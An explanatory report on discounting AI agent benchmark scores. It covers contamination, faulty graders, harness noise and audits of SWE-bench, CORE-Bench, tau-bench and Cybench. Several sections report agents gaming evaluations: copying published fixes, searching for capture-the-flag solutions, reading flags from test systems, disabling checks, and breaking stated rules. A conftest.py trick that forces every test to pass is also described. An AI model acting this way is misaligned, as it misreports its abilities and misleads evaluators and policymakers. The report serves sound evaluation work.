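# How much to discount reported AI agent benchmark scores in forecasting and policy

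## What an agent benchmark score measures and how it can be wrong

AI developers announce new models with scores on agent benchmarks, which are sets of tasks such as repairing software, operating a computer or attacking a test network. Some of those scores fall when someone checks them. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, reran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro without access to the internet or the code's later history. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. With that access, the model could often find and copy the repair that human programmers had already published.

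The headline score is the figure that a developer or leaderboard first publishes for a model on a benchmark. The corrected score is the figure for the same model and benchmark after an audit, a regrade or a rerun, and it is sometimes higher. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher found faults in the grading and the company gave the model a less restrictive setup.

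### How a run becomes a score

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers connect it to software that carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the output so that the model can choose its next step. The harness is this software plus the systems that assign tasks, limit what the model can access and collect the results.

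Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected changes that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the human programmer's fix and kept only the cases in which the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. A year later, professional developers screened most of these for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 of the tasks that passed this screening.

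One of the 500 comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. The issue text, a few lines long, describes a crash when the function kernS is called on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The crash happens because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this text and a copy of the codebase from before the repair, but not the tests. It searches the files, finds the function and edits it, and in a typical harness it can run the code to see whether the crash has gone. When it stops, the harness applies the agent's edits and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. For this task, the test calls kernS on the same expression and checks that the answer equals 2*x/(x-1). The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they check for damage to the rest of the library. The agent resolves the task only if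 every test in both groups passes, and it gets no partial credit.

Here the tests are the grader, the part of the benchmark that determines whether an attempt passes. In other benchmarks, the grader may be a script that compares an answer with a stored string or checks whether a booking exists in a database, or it may be a second language model that follows a written rubric.

The headline score is normally the percentage of tasks passed. Each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a score of 80% means 400 tasks passed. The score also depends on how attempts are counted. Most papers count one attempt per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-attempt score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is used. Counting a task as passed if any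 of several attempts succeeds gives a higher score, while requiring all of them to succeed gives a lower one. For example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

The number of tasks behind a reported score can also vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. An agent that passes 350 tasks would score 73.4% out of 477, but 70.0% out of 500 if the missing tasks count as failures.

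### Sources of error and their direction

A grader can accept an invalid solution (a false pass), which raises the score, or reject a valid one (a false fail), which lowers it. Errors can also come from the model's training, the harness, or the developer's choice of which result to publish.

Contamination, a model's exposure to benchmark answers, raises scores. Some of it happens in training, because developers train models on public code and SWE-bench is made of it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework, whose hidden tests required a parameter named edit_only that the issue text did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An equally able model that had not learned this in training would probably have failed. The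 test was also too strict, so an auditor who disallowed the pass because of contamination but kept the test would understate what the model can do.

A model can also find the answers while it works on the task. An agent with internet access can find the accepted fix on GitHub, and an agent without it can sometimes find the fix in the project's version history, if whoever packaged the task left the later changes in. This also raises the score, but it is easier to measure than contamination from training, because blocking access to an answer is easier than removing a memorized one from a trained model. Evaluators can block access and do a controlled rerun, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with one condition changed.

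When the task does not permit such a lookup, it is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade by a forbidden route. Several sources call this cheating. Other forms target the grader. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports agents that disabled the checks in a coding test, and agents on hacking tasks that crashed the target server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Every success of this kind raises the score. To find them, evaluators need a transcript audit, which reviews the recorded steps of an agent's runs to establish how it obtained each pass. Reviewers have to distinguish between cases, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does, by whether a shortcut was present, whether the agent used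 it, and whether the grader gave credit for it. An agent may open a file of hidden answers but not use them, in which case its score remains valid.

False passes also occur without any trickery. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, some requests are impossible by design, and the correct response is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that, as a result, an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. In coding benchmarks, the usual cause is incomplete tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found tasks in SWE-bench Pro whose tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes.

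False fails tend to come from tests that require more than the task states. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the issue reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot see. Programmers wrote such tests to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other correct solutions.

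Faults in the harness mostly lower scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traced failures on as many as 6% of tasks to infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The system was killing programs as soon as they exceeded a memory limit. Companies that host models for others also sometimes return empty or cut-off responses, and if the harness logs these as wrong answers, the model's score drops. Occasionally a fault helps the agent, as when Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left from earlier attempts.

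Reporting only the best of several configurations raises the reported score. In the original SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues tried each model with several input lengths and reported the best result, which for Anthropic's Claude 2 was 1.96%, against 1.22% at the worst setting. Noise alone can produce a gain. If five configurations are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will average about 1.7 points above the true rate.

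Comparisons in launch announcements are often unequal, since a company may tune the setup for its own model and copy older figures for its rivals. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 75.4% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. But Meta's table gave the same model a higher score on AutomationBench, 50.3% compared with 26.9% in Anthropic's, so the gap does not always favour the company that publishes the table.

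Under-elicitation is the opposite error. It means testing a model with too little compute, poor tools or poor prompts, so that the score understates what the model can do. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, for example, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with large compute budgets on benchmarks in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare, and concluded that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones.

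How much tuning is appropriate depends on what the score is for. Estimating what a model could do for skilled users requires the best configuration available, and even that may understate what they could achieve. Comparing two models requires equal conditions for both. Predicting everyday performance requires the setup that ordinary users will have.

### Inflation in points and as a share

Inflation is the headline score minus the corrected score. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, for a headline score of 80%, and auditors then find 30 false passes and 10 false fails. The corrected count is 380, or 76%. Inflation is 4 percentage points, which is 5% of the headline score (4 ÷ 80). The grader was wrong on 40 tasks, but the count fell by only 20 because the 10 false fails offset 10 of the false passes.

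For Opus 4.8 in Cursor's rerun, inflation was 14.1 points, or 16% of the original score. The same correction looks much larger when measured by the failure rate, which more than doubled from 12.9% to 27.0%. Inflation is negative when the headline score was too low. For the CORE-Bench revision it was −53 points, though part of that change came from the freer harness and not from better grading.

### Valid scores, useful work and dangerous capabilities

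A score can be correct on its own benchmark and still be a poor guide to anything else. To be correct even there, it must meet two conditions, which Zhu and colleagues call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when the grader awards a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. The empty responses on τ-bench violate task validity, while a wrong patch that passes weak tests violates outcome validity. Audits and regrades address these two kinds of error, and inflation measures their size.

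A score predicts useful work only if it correlates with performance in real deployment, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering too little of the ability it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of Python problems from public projects, and its screeners estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Epoch AI warns that results on it might not carry over to private codebases. Code that passes the tests may also fall short of what maintainers expect. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintainers reviewed passing patches and would have rejected many of them. Graders can also reject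 an answer that a customer would prefer. On the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the traveller better than the expected answer, and the grader marked it wrong.

Evidence about dangerous capabilities has to meet another standard, because it concerns what a model could do under favourable conditions. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy in its safety framework, and cautioned that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of that level. An agent that crashes a server to pass a hacking task has not shown the skill being tested, so the pass should not count. But a safety team may still learn something from the transcript of such cheating about what the agent can do and is inclined to try.

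A low score is weak reassurance if the model was given little compute during the test. AISI makes this point about a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured in human expert time) that it is predicted to complete half the time, or at another stated rate. Too little compute lowers the success rate and so shortens the estimated horizon. AISI still caps its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's explanation that without the cap, success rates are so high that horizons "become impossible to calculate".

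### Who relies on the scores

Forecasters extrapolate trends in scores and time horizons. An error of constant size shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, but an error that grows from one model to the next makes progress look faster than it is. The error grew between Anthropic's models in Cursor's reruns on SWE-bench Pro, where blocking access to the answers lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Opus 4.8's by more than 14. A forecaster who used the uncorrected scores would mistake better access to answers for better programming and expect future milestones too early.

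Developers' safety teams compare results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For these teams, an underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake because the company may then release a model without the safeguards it needs. An overestimate leads to extra expense and delay.

Regulators face a similar choice but have less room to change their minds. A regulatory trigger is a condition in law that subjects a developer or model to a duty. If that condition rested on a benchmark score, an error could burden the wrong company or exempt one that should be covered, and a later correction would reopen a decision that people had already acted on. Low-budget tests are a particular hazard. AISI has warned that they may lead policymakers as well as developers to underestimate models, as reported in MLex's *AI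 cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Buyers use scores to choose between products. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which external benchmark scores had come to be routinely used to choose models, and imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team around a vendor's "70% on SWE-bench Verified". Inflation that affected every product equally would have little effect on the ranking, though the director would still expect too much, but uneven inflation can lead buyers to choose the wrong vendor. Leads on these leaderboards are often only a few points, and Anthropic advises scepticism about any difference below 3 points until the test setups are documented and matched.

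## Audits of the tasks and the graders

An auditor can check a benchmark without running a new model on it, by reading the tasks and giving the grader answers known to be right or wrong. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues standardized these checks in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they compiled from 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. When they applied it to ten benchmarks, they found faults in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven, and in the reporting of results in all ten.

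Some of the errors were large. On KernelBench, where models write code for graphics chips, the grader tested each program on random values but never varied the inputs' shape or memory layout, so it passed programs that fail on other shapes or layouts. Zhu and colleagues rechecked a published batch and found that the reported share of correct programs was 31 percentage points too high. CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications, including a kind that works by making the database pause. The grader looked for the pause command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it, which raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

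Fault rates differ widely between benchmarks, so a forecaster cannot apply a rate measured on one benchmark to another. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent read the tasks in 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 77 of 225 tasks on the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot, but in none of the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

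### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that 59.4% of the tasks it examined were faulty, but it examined only the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks outside that group. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each audited task, and another team rechecked any fault they raised.

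Most of the faults lead the grader to reject correct fixes. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require specific implementation details. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation that the task never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. A SymPy task, for instance, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The choice of tasks partly explains this pattern, because overly strict tests show up in tasks that a model keeps failing, while tests too weak to catch a wrong fix are more likely to be in tasks the model passes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), though written by specialists, reports the direction wrongly, citing the audit as evidence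 of tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) extended the search for overly strict tests to all 500 tasks. They had two language models review each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. On tasks that had been classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On average, the 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

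Low pass rates could mean that the flagged tasks are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Counting these as solved would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. The true correction is probably smaller, because loosening a test can also let a wrong patch through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failing patches passed.

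Weak tests create an error in the other direction. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests for the same benchmark rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions. The top 30 averaged about 75% in Aggarwal and Hu's data, so the stronger tests would lower that average by roughly 15 points. The two lists of 30 may not match exactly, and neither project applied both corrections. Still, the two errors are similar in size and would largely cancel, so a score corrected for only one could be further from the truth than the headline score.

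The best evidence that a test is too strict is a correct patch that it rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looked for this kind of evidence in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built like SWE-bench. Wherever a test looked suspicious, a coding agent wrote a fix that followed the description but differed from the original fix in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, the tests rejected a fix that the model writing it considered a reasonable reading of the task. Models from two companies agreed on 963 of these. Language models still judged what was reasonable, but anyone who doubts a verdict can inspect the patch.

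OpenAI also found contamination, which raises scores. To test for it, the company gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to get details of the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Judge models rated how much each reply revealed and checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three tested models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini returned the corrected line of code for a Django task when given only the task's identification number.

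OpenAI did not say how many tasks memorization affected or how many points it added. It reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers thought almost impossible. If memorization explained all 31, it would account for 6.2 points. The true figure could be lower, because the model may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, or higher, because memorization may also have helped it on ordinary tasks. Developers have acknowledged the problem in their announcements. Ganhotra points to a note about memorization beside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, and to an Anthropic footnote saying that its screens had flagged some tasks in both benchmarks for Claude Opus 4.7.

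### SWE-bench Pro and the 80.3% score

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI used an automated filter to check the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and this flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

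The reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that lenient tests were the most common problem in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. A random sample includes tasks that models routinely pass, where weak tests raise scores the most. However, the sample was small, and the author relied partly on Claude's analysis.

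A larger repair effort again found mostly faults that make correct solutions fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on review. When they rewrote an instruction to fix a confirmed fault, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text. They classified 403 of the 480 changed or discarded tasks as having faults that could make correct solutions fail, such as an unstated requirement or a broken grading script. Another 56 gave away part of the solution or had tests that were too weak. The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but this is not an error rate, because for 223 of them the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop a script from running tests the task did not need, and 15 others were reworded without fixing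 a defect.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken includes tasks with weak tests, which are easier to pass than they should be and so don't lower the highest score an agent could earn honestly. Excluding those tasks, the broken share is 23.3% by the agents' count and 24.7% by the engineers'. If no agent could honestly pass any of the remaining broken tasks, the highest possible honest score would be between 75% and 77%, still a few points below 80.3%.

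An agent can sometimes pass a strict test, though, because following a project's naming habits may lead it to the name that the hidden test expects. If an agent passed 31% of the faulty quarter, the rate that Aggarwal and Hu found for flagged tasks on SWE-bench Verified, it would gain about 8 points. It would then need to pass about 97% of the remaining tasks to reach 80.3% overall. That rate is high but not absurd. On the repaired benchmark, with the internet blocked, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and three other systems scored about 97% or more.

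The 31% comes from another source, and some of those passes may themselves have come from memory. The calculation shows only that a score of 80.3% does not prove cheating. The score does imply that the model passed some tasks with faulty tests, but we cannot tell from it whether the model guessed well, remembered the answer or looked it up. There was separate evidence to suspect lookups. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from project histories.

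### Regrades that raised scores

Better grading accounts for only about a third of the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score from 42% to 95%. The model scored 42% with the benchmark's original harness, CORE-Agent, which the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team had built to compare many models on equal terms. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's December 2025 account, reports that the score rose 36 points to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Correcting the grading of nine tasks added the remaining 17 points.

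To allow for variation between runs, the team that built the benchmark ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. If all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the grader could wrongly fail an answer over a tiny rounding difference. Some other tasks were so vague that the grader marked valid interpretations wrong. After checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, the team accepted them on eight tasks and removed a ninth because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

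These errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in a form the grader did not expect. False fails of this kind take more points from stronger models, so they can make progress look slower than it is. Jain's reruns showed the reverse, with inflation growing as Anthropic's models improved. Switching the harness from CORE-Agent to Claude Code had a less predictable effect. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1 by almost 10 points.

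Checks that concentrate on failures tend to raise scores, because they have little chance of finding a false pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its audit of 150 runs, all of which had been scored as failures on five benchmarks. Such audits are still worth doing because they can find large errors. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld had broken because the websites they relied on had changed. This lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 points on the Chrome tasks.

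HAL itself underrated a group of agents by recording ungraded runs as failures. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined HAL's results for nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks. HAL had run each model in two harnesses, one written for τ-bench and one general-purpose. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the models scored 13 points lower in the general-purpose harness. However, τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general-purpose harness often sent a last message and stopped without triggering that ending. HAL stored these runs as failures. The grader had graded 98% of the runs in the specialised harness but only 51% in the general-purpose one.

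Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs, without rerunning any model. The general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Much of this gain reflects a lenient rule. Most of the new passes came from tasks that only require reading the database, and the grader passes those whenever the database is unchanged, even if the response is empty. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%, but Liu confirmed that all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error within five weeks and now describe the affected scores as a lower bound, but they have not changed the published numbers.

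Regrading can also introduce errors. τ²-bench has a command for scoring saved runs under newer rules, and Liu tried it on four older sets of airline results. New criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks reversed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs, some in each direction, and changed models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points. On the telecom tasks, the command misidentified the type of four files and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 99% to 17%, and the command still printed a result. Anyone who saw only the new score might have thought it corrected a hugely inflated one.

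### Flaws that an agent could exploit

Some audits look for ways to pass without doing the task. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find such exploits and prove that they work. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent can change every test result to a pass by adding nine lines of code in a file named conftest.py, which Python's usual testing tool loads automatically. The harness restores the official test files before grading but leaves other files that the agent has added.

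BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The exploits are realistic because Wang and colleagues restricted BenchJack to information and actions that a model would have during an ordinary evaluation. However, the exploits show only what a model could gain, so they are not enough to correct any model's score. An agent that used the conftest.py exploit throughout SWE-bench Verified would score 100%, while the 30 best submissions average about 75%. Zhu and colleagues similarly showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files. That is a reason to fix the benchmark and inspect high scores on it, but it is not evidence that any agent had overwritten the files.

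Fixing a known exploit may not make a benchmark safe. After one round of patches, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits stopped working, but when Wang and colleagues ran the system again, it found new ones. That round cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds removed every exploit that BenchJack could find on OSWorld and on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. SWE-bench Verified and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round because their graders rely on an environment that the agent can alter, which a small patch cannot fix.

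Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, offer a careful method for determining how a flaw affects scores. They checked whether 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks work as described, and confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader. For each defect they could trace, they asked separately whether a task's grader reads data that the defect can alter, whether an agent's actions trigger the defect, and whether the verdict changes as a result.

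A defect can expose many tasks to misgrading even if it changes few published scores. τ²-bench's telecom tasks include a tool that adds data to a customer's phone line. Its description says that the line must be active, but someone had disabled the check, so the tool will also top up and bill a suspended line. In 1,135 of 2,285 tasks, the grader reads data that this defect can alter. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers it, because they only top up active lines. Bellibatlu and colleagues altered 1,120 of these solutions so that the top-up happened while the line was suspended. The grader passed all 1,120, and failed all of them once the researchers had repaired the tool. They did not measure how often real agents top up suspended lines, so the defect's effect on published scores is unknown and may be zero.

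MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's electronic records, and its flaw affects what every score means on tasks that require changing a record. The benchmark never changes a record, but its tool tells the agent that each change has succeeded, and the grader uses that message as evidence. The designers described this simplification in their paper but did not disclose it to the agents. The published success rates for 12 models on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33%, measure whether the agent sent a correctly written request. They may still rank the models sensibly, but they do not measure whether an agent can tell that a record has changed.

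### From a benchmark's faults to one model's score

A count of faulty tasks limits how much a particular model's score might need correcting, but the limits are often wide. If 82 tasks on SWE-bench Verified reject correct fixes, a model's true score could be up to 16.4 points above its reported score, but only if it failed all 82 with correct fixes. If it passed them all, or if its fixes were wrong anyway, its score would need no correction for those faults. An auditor needs the model's result on each task and the patches it wrote to work out the actual correction.

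An average correction from other models is a poor substitute for one measured on the model itself. Liu found a grading error on HAL that was the same for all nine models, but correcting it raised GPT-4.1 by 7 points and o4-mini by 20, because the models differed in how often their conversations ended in the way the grader required. The effects of contamination and exploits are even harder to estimate for a particular model. Inspecting the tasks and tests can show that an answer was available, but showing whether it affected the score requires a transcript audit or a controlled rerun. Even copying does not always inflate a score. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied published fixes on 351 tasks that it solved, and 237 of those passes held up when they blocked GitHub.

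Outsiders often lack the records they need to do any of this. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the results of its SWE-bench Pro audit without saying which tasks were broken, so other developers cannot use the audit to recalculate their own scores. He proposes that leaderboards publish audit results with each score, along with the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. He would hold companies' private benchmarks to the same standard. For example, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them.

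## Audits of what agents did in their runs

A transcript audit can often show whether an agent worked out an answer or found it somewhere. A large evaluation produces thousands of transcripts, many of them over a hundred messages long, so auditors often have language models read them first.

### Dreadnode's audit of Cybench

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player attacks a system or analyses a file to recover a hidden string called the flag. The challenges come from past competitions, and many have solutions posted online. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Dreadnode ran 22 models from seven developers on the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty challenges. Every model had the same harness, which included a command line, tools for searching and reading the web, and a 30-minute limit per challenge.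 Each model attempted each challenge under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts.

In the baseline condition, where the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of their runs on average. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) showed signs of cheating, and only 26.1% of runs ended in a pass without them. All but one of the 22 models tried a shortcut at least once. Of the 167 runs with such an attempt, 161 included a web search for a published solution, and in 15 the agent looked for the flag in the test system's own files or settings. Searches for general hacking techniques did not count as shortcuts.

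The researchers detected cheating in four stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and classified the agent's actions. The researchers checked several hundred transcripts by hand and found that this judge often missed cheating in those longer than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They therefore added a second stage, a program that searched every transcript for suspicious text, such as a competition's name in a web query. The program raised many false alarms, because an agent that has legitimately broken into the target may then send it a command to read the flag. In the third stage, the judge reviewed in context anything that only the program had marked as suspicious. Finally, a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements and checked the judge's medium-confidence verdicts. The researchers did not measure the judge's error rate beforehand and relied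 on an earlier study of a similar judge.

A model can cheat on a challenge that it could have solved without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues classified searches by intent, so a query naming the competition counted as tainted even if the agent found nothing useful. Removing every tainted pass leaves only the challenges that the models demonstrably solved by themselves, and they may have been able to solve more. The other two conditions help to estimate how many more, because they gave the same models the same challenges but forbade shortcuts. In those conditions, the models solved 36.0% and 34.4% of the challenges without any sign of cheating. Compared with those rates, the baseline score was inflated by about 6 or 7 points, rather than the 15 points implied by removing every tainted pass.

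The difference is larger for some models. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges at baseline but only two cleanly, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. When told not to cheat, it solved nine cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 at baseline, eight cleanly, and solved 20 cleanly when given the same instruction. Both models had often looked for answers to challenges they could probably have solved. These comparisons are rough because each model attempted each challenge only once per condition. The researchers estimate that chance alone can change a model's total by about four challenges.

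An evaluator could instead discard every run in which the agent tried to cheat and score only the rest. At baseline this gives 132 passes in 339 runs, or 38.9%, which is too high if agents tend to look for shortcuts on the challenges they find hardest. Corrected scores from the same transcripts therefore range from 26% to 39%, depending on how the evaluator treats runs with attempted cheating. The lowest figure suits a buyer who wants proof of unaided success. For a safety team estimating what a model can do, the solves without cheating under the stricter instructions are more useful, since a model that copied an answer may have been able to find it on its own.

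### What instructions can prevent

The milder of the two instructions told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test system. The stricter one listed forbidden actions, and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that any cheating would mean automatic failure. The share of runs with an attempt fell from 33.0% at baseline to 18.6% under the milder instruction and 8.5% under the stricter one. The tainted share of passes fell from 37.1% to 14.7% and then 5.9%. (The middle figures leave out Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without attempting the challenges.)

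Most of this improvement came from fewer web searches. Under the stricter instruction, runs with such searches fell from 161 at baseline to 25, while runs in which the agent looked for the flag inside the test system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models looked there under the stricter instruction but not at baseline. Eight models still produced at least one tainted pass, and in seven runs the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. No one had forbidden web searches at baseline, so the baseline runs with searches are better evidence of contaminated scores than of disobedience.

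Strict wording may also reduce the number of challenges a model solves cleanly. Opus 4.8 solved 20 challenges cleanly under the milder instruction but 14 under the stricter one, a larger drop than the researchers would expect from chance in a single comparison. But across all the models, clean solves barely changed between the two instructions.

Other experiments disagree about how well instructions work. Kouremetis and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that no agent can pass honestly, where stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) includes a comparison in which reward hacking was more common when the instructions asked for the intended method, at 95% compared with 80%. A shorter post by Kouremetis (2026), also titled *Every Model Cheats*, reports that the instructions increased cheating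 in four models, but the full paper attributes such increases to chance. An evaluator who relies on an instruction therefore needs to test it on each model, and cutting off access to the answers remains safer.

### Cheating attempts in the UK's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers agents' runs on AISI's own capture-the-flag tests. It counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside a task's defined scope or does something the task's rules prohibit to take a shortcut. An AI monitor checked 475 runs for each of five models. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), the share of runs with a cheating attempt was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have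 missed some attempts.

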